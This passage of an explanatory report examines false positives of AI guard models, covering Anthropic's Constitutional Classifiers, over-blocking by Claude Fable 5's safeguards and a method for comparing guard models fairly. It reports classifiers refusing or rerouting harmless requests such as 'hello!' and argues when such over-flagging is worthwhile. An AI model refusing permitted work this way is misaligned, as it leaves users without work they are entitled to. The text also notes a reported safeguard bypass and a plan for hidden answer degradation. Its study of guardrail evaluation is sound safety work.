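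| Hard share of harmless prompts | Overall false-positive rate | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07% | about 700 | 56% |
| 1% | 0.25% | about 2,500 | 27% |
| 10% | 2.0% | about 20,400 | 4% |

Applying the 20% rate to all traffic would predict about 200,000 wrong flags. The first row might describe a recipe app, and the last row might describe a security company's assistant. An operator can estimate *h* by labelling a random sample of the application's own prompts, but the sample has to be large, because if the true share is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 contains about one hard prompt.

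### Refusal rates of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Few developers publish figures from live traffic. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has done so for its Constitutional Classifiers, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. The original design had one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, so its figures cover both input and output guardrails.

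*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude.ai. That is about 19 more refusals. With so few cases, the true increase could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A linear probe, which is a classifier that uses the main model's internal activations and needs very little compute, monitors every exchange. It passes suspicious ones to a second classifier built on a small Claude model, and the system combines the two scores. The researchers tested this on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where the system scores live requests without acting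 on them. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges ended in a refusal. The probe can be wrong most of the time and still be useful because its false positives use little computing and the user never notices them.

The paper sets the 0.05% against the earlier 0.38%, which looks like a sevenfold improvement. Its own comparison of four systems suggests a smaller one:

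| System | Share of production traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attack attempts | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 18.7 | 100 |
| Single classifier for prompt and response | 0.038% | 8.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage version without the probe | 0.036% | 8.8 | 28 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 5.1 | 3.5 |

The rebuilt older design already refused only 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% must come from something other than the new architecture, perhaps the threshold, the training data or the traffic. The 0.38% is also a share of conversations, while the 0.073% is a share of queries. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it, but its main advantage is that it uses much less compute. It also looks the most robust, though the vulnerability rates are based on very few discoveries (13, 2, 5 and 1).

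Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In production, one refused nearly twice as often as the other. The probe and two other classifiers also had equal refusal rates on WildChat, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other two did. Equal refusal rates on general chat therefore don't guarantee equal rates on a company's own traffic, let alone on its borderline prompts.

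The researchers counted refusals without sorting them into right and wrong ones, so none of these figures is a false-positive rate. A refusal rate of 0.05% means the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%, but it doesn't determine precision. If 50 requests in a million were real attempts to get help with such weapons, and the system refused them all, 450 of its 500 refusals would be wrong. The low rate was also measured on a narrow task. A guardrail that screens for every kind of harm has many more borderline prompts to get wrong.

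### The Claude Fable 5 safeguards

Anthropic's next set of classifiers covered a much wider range of requests and drew far more complaints. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Classifiers checked requests to Fable 5 for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). When one flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

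Anthropic said fallbacks happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and that the classifiers sometimes caught harmless requests. The 5% includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05% for the Constitutional Classifiers. If each session had 20 requests, and each request had the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of requests.

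Anthropic set its classifiers to block many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of probably benign requests a "safety margin". The margin amounts to a low blocking threshold, and it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. By its own later account, Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, had warned in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the classifiers might reroute some legitimate scientific and security work.

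Customers complained within a day. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported that harmless questions were being refused, which had already annoyed security researchers after earlier releases. The strangest examples came from outside security. According to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, Mike Famulare of the Institute for Disease Modeling found that nearly every coding session switched to Opus on the first turn, even when the only message was "hello!". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a fallback on the question "What is protein?", which worked normally soon afterwards. Silicon Canals reported that Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for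 launch".

The classifiers may have flagged the greeting because of text that the user never typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says they check everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results. It also says that people who do routine security work should expect "high fallback rates".

Not all of those fallbacks are mistakes by Anthropic's standards. Anthropic sorts security requests into four classes:

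| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until the company can restrict access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, reverse-engineering malware | Allow |

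A penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems to find weaknesses) may be blocked because the policy prohibits the request, and a more accurate classifier would still block it. Blocking a developer who is debugging ordinary code is a false positive. The distinction can be narrow, since reverse-engineering malware is benign on this list and debugging it is prohibited. The block disrupts both users' work in much the same way, but a benchmark labelled by Anthropic's policy would count only the developer's block as an error.

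### How Anthropic adjusted them

Anthropic first made the safeguards stricter. It suspended the model on June 12 after a US export-control order and restored it on July 1 with an additional classifier, built after Amazon researchers reported a way around the existing ones. The company said the new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

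Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten constitution and a retrained classifier, introduced in August, cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Everyday health and study questions benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer security interventions per session. The announcement also describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the reduction came from a decision to let the model look for software vulnerabilities. Some of the interventions that disappeared were intended under the old policy and were not false positives, so the classifier's accuracy improved by less than the figure suggests.

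Both percentages are reductions from an unpublished starting rate, and neither is reported with the change in the miss rate. Anthropic says it checked that the new biology classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research requests, but it gives no number, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better separation of harmful and benign requests and how much from a higher threshold.

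Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Blocking, falling back and human review

The harm from a false positive depends on what the application does after the flag. A plain block does the most harm per prompt, because the user gets no answer and has to reword the request, go elsewhere or give up. On Anthropic's API, a flagged request stops unless the customer has set up a fallback, so one false positive can halt an automated job. Anthropic also charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, in biology, distillation and AI development, to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in those categories, but honest users blocked there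 are still charged for requests that return no output.

With a fallback, the user still gets an answer. The loss is close to zero for "What is protein?", which Opus can answer well, but larger for work that needs the stronger model. One flag can also affect many later requests, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. After the switch, the original message may trigger the classifier again.

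Anthropic's benchmark results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, give a rough measure of the loss. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Opus usually completed the tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened, so those interventions probably caused much of the five-point gap. Some of the gap may be noise, and the benchmark's mix of tasks differs from ordinary use.

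Fallbacks can also interfere with model evaluations. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or sent them to Opus.

A hidden fallback is worse than a visible one, because users who don't know about an error can't report it or work around it. Anthropic at first planned to reduce the quality of Fable 5's answers on frontier AI development without telling the user. After an outcry, it apologised and made the intervention visible, but warned in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the company had estimated that the hidden version would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would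 have been affected. AI developers probably send more than an average share, which would lower that figure, but they still can't infer much about their own rate from an average over all traffic.

Human review spares some users a wrong block but takes staff time. At two minutes per flag, the 10,890 flags in the opening example take 363 hours, or 24 minutes for every harmful prompt found. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, review takes 47 hours, or about three minutes per harmful prompt. Reviewing the 5.5% of traffic that the Constitutional Classifiers' probe escalates would take more than 1,800 hours per million exchanges, so a second classifier is the only practical option at that stage.

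Users also have to wait if reviewers decide before the model answers, and people who see only the text still disagree about borderline prompts. Review also reduces privacy. Anthropic required 30-day retention of all Fable 5 traffic, partly to help it find false positives, so some outside evaluators withheld confidential test prompts. Under a newer scheme for businesses, the customer stores the data and by default does any human review, which protects the customer's privacy but gives it more work.

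### When one miss outweighs many false positives

A precision of 8% can be worth accepting. Anthropic defends its biology safeguards by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic, while a false positive sends a student or a doctor to a weaker model. The company adds that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

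If a miss is *R* times as bad as a false positive, the cost-based threshold is a probability of harm of 1/(1 + *R*). When *R* is 99, the threshold is 1%, and it is still right even though 99 in 100 of the prompts just above it will be harmless.

The same ratio decides which guard model to buy. Suppose a cautious model detects 70% of harmful prompts with 0.05% false positives, and an aggressive one detects 90% with 1%. On a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, the aggressive model prevents 200 more misses and adds about 9,490 false positives, so it is the better choice if *R* is above about 47. The table gives total costs, with one false positive as the unit:

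| Cost ratio R | No guardrail | Cautious model | Aggressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | **3,500** | 10,990 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 30,500 | **19,990** |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 300,500 | **109,990** |

If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the aggressive model is worse than having no guardrail. If falling back to a weaker model makes each false positive a tenth as bad as a block, while a miss stays as bad as before, the ratio rises to 100 and the aggressive model becomes the better choice. This is the best argument for Anthropic's design, provided that the weaker model can't give an attacker much help.

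If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, this argument implies that blocking every prompt is better than having no guardrail once *R* exceeds 999. Anthropic's treatment of biology at launch was close to a blanket block, though it was limited to that subject and softened by the fallback. A real classifier should do better than blocking everything, but the result depends heavily on *R*, which nobody can measure well for catastrophic harms.

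The harm from a miss also depends on what the attacker gains from it. The main model might refuse anyway, or the attacker might be able to get the same help elsewhere. When Anthropic examined the bypass that Amazon had reported, it found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so that miss gave an attacker little. Anthropic applies the same reasoning in its security policy, which is meant to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find and to allow much of the rest.

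False positives can reduce safety as well as annoy users. If a guardrail blocks a security team's request for help finding a flaw, the team may leave it open for an attacker. Because these consequences vary so much by subject, a single threshold for all harms will usually be wrong for some of them. An operator might reasonably use a ratio of 10 for profanity, which favors the cautious model, and 1,000 for biological weapons, which favors the aggressive one.

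## Running a fair comparison of guard models

A fair comparison tests guard models for one application and shows how much the result depends on the tester's choices. It has seven steps:

1. Write down the application's policy.
2. Sample prompts from the intended use.
3. Add separate groups of hard benign, contested and disguised harmful prompts.
4. Have several people label the prompts, and keep their disagreements.
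5. Set every guard model to the same false-positive rate on ordinary traffic.
6. Report the results for each group separately.
7. Recompute the ranking with other shares of borderline prompts and other label rules.

If the winner changes in step 7, the tester should report when each guard model wins instead of publishing a single ranking.

### The policy and the prompts

The policy comes first because the labels depend on it. Kang and colleagues criticise existing benchmarks for relying on ad hoc lists of risks that match few real operating requirements. A useful policy gives borderline examples, such as a love scene between adults or a question about how a virus spreads.

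Guard models that accept a policy at run time should receive this one. The guideline that Artificial Analysis wrote for ShieldGemma covered more than the four kinds of harm the model is advertised to detect. That made ShieldGemma's task harder, but a buyer who needs the whole policy enforced would want to know how well the model enforces it.

A random sample of the application's traffic shows how often each guard model would interrupt ordinary users. The developer of a new product can use prompts from a trial with the intended users. But such a sample contains few harmful prompts. If one in a thousand is harmful, a sample of 10,000 contains about ten, too few to measure a detection rate.

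The tester has to collect harmful and borderline prompts separately and keep them in separate groups. Pooling them fixes the share of borderline prompts, and the ranking of two guard models can reverse when that share passes a certain point. Complaints about blocked prompts are a good source of hard benign prompts, and specialists can write others.

### Labels and disagreements

The people who label the prompts should know the policy but not the guard models' verdicts. If the tester keeps each person's vote, anyone can later apply a strict rule (harmful if at least one person says so), a majority rule, or a lenient rule (harmful only if everyone says so).

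Three people are too few to identify contested prompts reliably. If the population is evenly split on a prompt, three randomly chosen people will all agree a quarter of the time, while five will all agree about 6% of the time.

Collecting more labels per prompt usually means labelling fewer prompts, and the evidence on this trade-off is mixed. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) favoured many more raters per item for more subjective labels, including the DICES safety ratings. In one analysis, the best number of raters per item on DICES rose from 40 to 100 once the method accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

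The difference may arise because people's disagreements about harm tend to persist, while much of the disagreement about translations is noise. A reasonable compromise is to collect one label for most ordinary prompts and five or more for prompts that people might dispute.

Correcting the labels after the test can introduce a new bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* re-examined 1,420 apparent failures and classed 731 as labelling mistakes, 648 as real errors and 41 as controversial. Even if all those judgements are right, checking only one model's failures favours that model. It gets credit where it disagreed with a wrong label, but the wrong labels it matched are never corrected. It is fairer to review every prompt that any guard model seems to get wrong, hide the models' verdicts from the reviewers, and apply the corrections to all the models.

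### Matching the false-positive rates

To make detection rates comparable, the tester sets each guard model's threshold so that every model flags the same share of harmless prompts from ordinary traffic, such as 0.1%. That share should be one the operator would accept in practice, because the model with the highest detection rate at 0.1% may not have the highest at 1%.

If a guard model returns only a verdict, the tester can measure its false-positive rate and set the adjustable models to match.

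The threshold also needs a check on new prompts. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) does this by dividing the observed false-positive rate by the target rate. It defines a guardrail as damaged if an update to the underlying language model at least doubles its false positives or cuts them by at least half.

Even without an update, a small sample can cause an error nearly that large. At a target false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless prompts produce only ten false positives, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.05% and 0.18%. With 100,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%. If harmful prompts are rare, people can check only the flagged prompts and treat the rest as harmless.

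Choosing a guard model's threshold by F1 can make the model flag every prompt, harmful or not. Ding and colleagues reset the thresholds of several guard models for each of the three answer keys in the FlexBench benchmark. Under the strict key, where half of the prompts are harmful, Llama Guard 3 then had an F1 of 66.67%. A model that flags everything would get exactly the same F1, so Llama Guard 3 was probably flagging everything at its new threshold.

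### How many prompts the test needs

Suppose two guard models have false-positive rates of 1% and 2%. If the tester runs them on different prompts, the number of harmless prompts needed for each model is about

n = 7.85 × [F₁(1 − F₁) + F₂(1 − F₂)] / (F₁ − F₂)²

where F₁ and F₂ are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference between equally good models. Here the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per guard model.

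Small differences between low rates need very large samples, but large differences on borderline prompts don't:

| Rates to tell apart | Prompts per guard model |
|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 50% and 80% | about 36 |

XSTest's 250 safe prompts are enough to distinguish a guard model that flags 10% of such prompts from one that flags 20%, but not one that flags 1% from one that flags 2%.

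Running both guard models on the same prompts saves work because each prompt tests both models. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024) give a medical example in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*. In their example, telling 90% accuracy from 95% takes 438 patients if everyone has both tests, but 870 (435 per test) if each test has a separate group.

The second saving comes from overlap in the errors. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test for comparing two classifiers on the same items. It uses only the items on which exactly one classifier is right, because the others don't favour either. For false positives, the number of shared prompts needed is about

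n = 7.85 × d / (F₁ − F₂)²

where *d* is the share of harmless prompts that exactly one of the two guard models flags. For rates of 1% and 2%, the answer depends on how many of the better model's false positives the other model also produces:

| Overlap in false positives | d | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 2.96% | about 2,320 |
| Half | 2% | about 1,570 |
| All | 1% | about 785 |

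The formula in *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) gives the same numbers. Guard models' errors probably overlap somewhat, since the models tend to react to the same alarming words. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing language models on shared questions for this reason.

The overlap is hard to guess in advance. In a pancreatic cancer study that McCray and colleagues describe, comparing detection rates required from 186 to 598 patients, depending on the overlap. They suggest estimating it partway through the study. A tester of guard models can estimate it earlier by running the candidates on unlabelled traffic and counting how often they disagree.

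These formulas assume unrelated prompts, but ten rewordings of one request may provide little more information than a single version. When Miller accounted for groups of related questions, the standard error (the usual measure of sampling uncertainty) on one reading test tripled. A tester would then need nine times as many prompts for the same precision.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses the problem by resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical language-model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

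A significant result from a small test needs caution too. Card and colleagues point out that it tends to exaggerate the true difference, because only an unusually large observed gap would have reached significance.

### Reporting the groups and recomputing the ranking

Each group's results should include the number of prompts and a margin of error. HiveTrace, which runs a public leaderboard of guard models, keeps false positives and misses separate until its final score. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of harmless prompts let through. A model that detects 95% of harmful prompts but lets through only half of the harmless ones scores 66%, whereas a simple average would give it 72.5%. However, HiveTrace publishes no sample sizes or confidence intervals, and warns that small differences in rank may be meaningless.

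Publishing every verdict is better than publishing only totals, because totals don't show how often two guard models disagree. *Exstill* ran its guard models and their competitors on the same 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks. Anyone with the individual verdicts could reweight a test like this for a different application.

Recomputing under other label rules can change the winner even after the tester adjusts the thresholds. On FlexBench, leaving aside the researchers' own FlexGuard, the leaders after adjustment were:

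| Answer key | Leader | F1 of the leader | F1 of Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Qwen3Guard | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Moderate | Doubao-1.8 | 79.9% | 75.2% |
| Loose | Doubao-1.8 | 73.8% | 67.1% |

Doubao-1.8, a general language model from ByteDance, received written criteria for each key. Its lead needs an outside check because some of the FlexBench researchers work at ByteDance, and an earlier Doubao model probably proposed the labels that people then corrected. The evidence for this is that the paper's figures for agreement between people and the labelling model match those it gives for Doubao-1.6-Pro. Still, a buyer who saw only the results under the strict key would not know that Qwen3Guard's lead depended on that key.

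### Safety-Flag as a worked case

The Safety-Flag benchmark, which Hu completed in July 2026, follows several of these steps. It takes about 200 items from each of seven datasets, roughly half harmful and half harmless, and runs every model on the same items. Hu reports both error rates and publishes each verdict with its confidence. The table shows the results for six general language models, including the error rate that remains if people review the half of the items on which the model is least confident:

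| Model | False-positive rate | Miss rate | Error rate | Error rate on the rest after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B flags 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B misses 54% of the harmful ones. Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the formal ranking because it ran at different numerical precision on different datasets. The other five models stay in the same order when any one dataset is dropped, whether they are ranked by F1 or by how much they lean toward over-flagging rather than missing harm. The calibration ranking is less stable, and its correlation with the full ranking drops to 0.70 without Aegis.

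The two extreme results depend partly on how Hu asked the question. Each model had to answer "A" to flag an item or "B" to let it pass. Hu repeated the test on three datasets with the letters swapped, and Llama-3.1-8B's false-positive rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, a set of moral judgements, OLMo-2-7B went from flagging 3% of the harmless items to 73%. Rewording the policy had less effect, changing which kind of error was more common in one of 12 cases. A comparison that includes general models should therefore try more than one layout of the instruction.

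Hu also tested four specialised guard models on six of the datasets, leaving out Ethics because moral judgements are not what these models screen for:

| Guard model | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% |

All four guard models have lower false-positive rates than the general models' average of 33%, though that average would be about 23% without Llama-3.1-8B. WildGuard beats Aegis on both rates, but each was trained on data that overlaps with one of the datasets. Because Hu compares the models at their own default settings, we can't tell from the table whether WildGuard would detect more than Llama Guard 3 if both flagged 5% of harmless items. Readers could check this using the published confidence scores.

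Safety-Flag also weighs false positives against false negatives, and recommends OLMo-2-7B among the general models when at most 5% of content is harmful and the two errors are equally bad. Under those assumptions, having no guardrail would be better. When 5% of content is harmful, OLMo-2-7B makes about 12 errors per 100 items, while letting everything through results in five.

Other limits affect how far the results apply to input guardrails in late 2026:

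- The general models in the main table are small and old, with at most 32 billion parameters.
- All items are in English and none is a longer conversation. Some are not prompts at all but statements, described actions or pairs of prompts and responses.
- With about 100 harmless items per dataset, a false-positive rate of 10% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.
- ToxiGen rates statements for toxicity from 1 to 5. Hu counts 1 and 2 as harmless and 4 and 5 as harmful, and excludes items rated 3.

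The last choice removes the prompts most likely to be contested, so Safety-Flag's stable ranking is weak evidence that a ranking would hold if the tester treated contested prompts differently.

### Sending uncertain prompts to people

When a guard model abstains, it leaves the decision to a human reviewer. In Safety-Flag, sending the least confident half of the items to review cut the average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%. Sending only the least confident fifth cut it to 21%.

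The 15% error rate applies only to the half of the items that the models still decide. With perfect review of the other half, errors would fall to about 7.6% of all items, compared with 13% if the models sent a random half to review. If the reviewers got 10% of the uncertain items wrong, the total would be about 12.6%, only slightly better than perfect review of a random half.

Review helps most when a model is less confident about its wrong answers than about its right ones. It cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by two-thirds but OLMo-2-7B's by less than a quarter, even though OLMo-2-7B had the lowest calibration error of the five ranked models. A buyer who plans to use human review should measure how much it reduces errors rather than infer this from calibration.

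Few operators could review half of their traffic, so a more realistic comparison fixes the number of prompts that staff can review in a day, lets each guard model select which prompts they see, and counts the errors that remain after review. The comparison should include disguised harmful prompts, since a guard model that confidently passes an attack will never send it to a reviewer.

### Choosing for a chatbot and a biology service

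Consider two invented guard models, Alder and Birch, that a tester has set to the same false-positive rate on ordinary prompts:

| Group | Alder flags | Birch flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Hard benign prompts | 4% | 15% |
| Contested prompts | 20% | 60% |
| Plain harmful prompts | 95% | 95% |
| Disguised harmful prompts | 50% | 80% |

The models look identical on plain prompts. On hard benign and disguised prompts, they differ enough for a small test to detect, with about 110 hard benign prompts and 36 disguised prompts per model.

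A consumer chatbot receives a million prompts, including 10,000 hard benign, 5,000 contested, 900 plain harmful and 100 disguised harmful ones. Its policy allows the contested prompts, most of which ask for romantic fiction. Alder produces 2,384 false positives and 95 misses, and Birch produces 5,484 and 65. If the operator considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false positive, Alder is the better choice, but two changes would reverse that:

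| Chatbot scenario | Cost with Alder | Cost with Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy allows contested prompts | **4,300** | 6,800 |
| Policy prohibits contested prompts | 83,300 | **43,800** |
| Allowed, with ten times as many disguised prompts | 13,300 | **10,400** |

The table measures the harm from errors in units of one false positive. The second row probably overstates the harm of letting romantic fiction through, but Birch would do better there even if a miss were only as bad as a false positive. The tester should recommend Alder for the policy as written, and warn that a stricter policy or a surge in attacks would favour Birch.

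The biology service helps researchers plan experiments. Of 100,000 prompts, 30,000 are hard benign, 5,000 are contested, 10 are plainly harmful and 40 are disguised. If the policy allows the contested prompts, Birch produces 5,300 more false positives than Alder and 12 fewer misses. Birch is therefore the better choice if a miss is more than about 440 times as bad as a false positive, which is plausible when a miss could mean helping someone make a biological weapon. If the policy prohibits the contested prompts, the case for Birch is stronger.

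Artificial Analysis similarly advises that consumer chat should generally favour letting safe content through, while high-stakes uses should favour detection. The biology result also depends on how many attackers there are. With 10 disguised prompts instead of 40, Birch would need a cost ratio of nearly 1,800.

Birch would also interrupt about 7.6% of the biology service's harmless prompts. Reviewing those flags by hand at two minutes each would take about 250 hours. Before accepting that workload, the operator should lower Alder's threshold until it produces as many false positives on the service's own traffic as Birch does. If Alder then detects more than 80% of the disguised prompts and still detects the plain ones, it is the better choice for the biology service as well.
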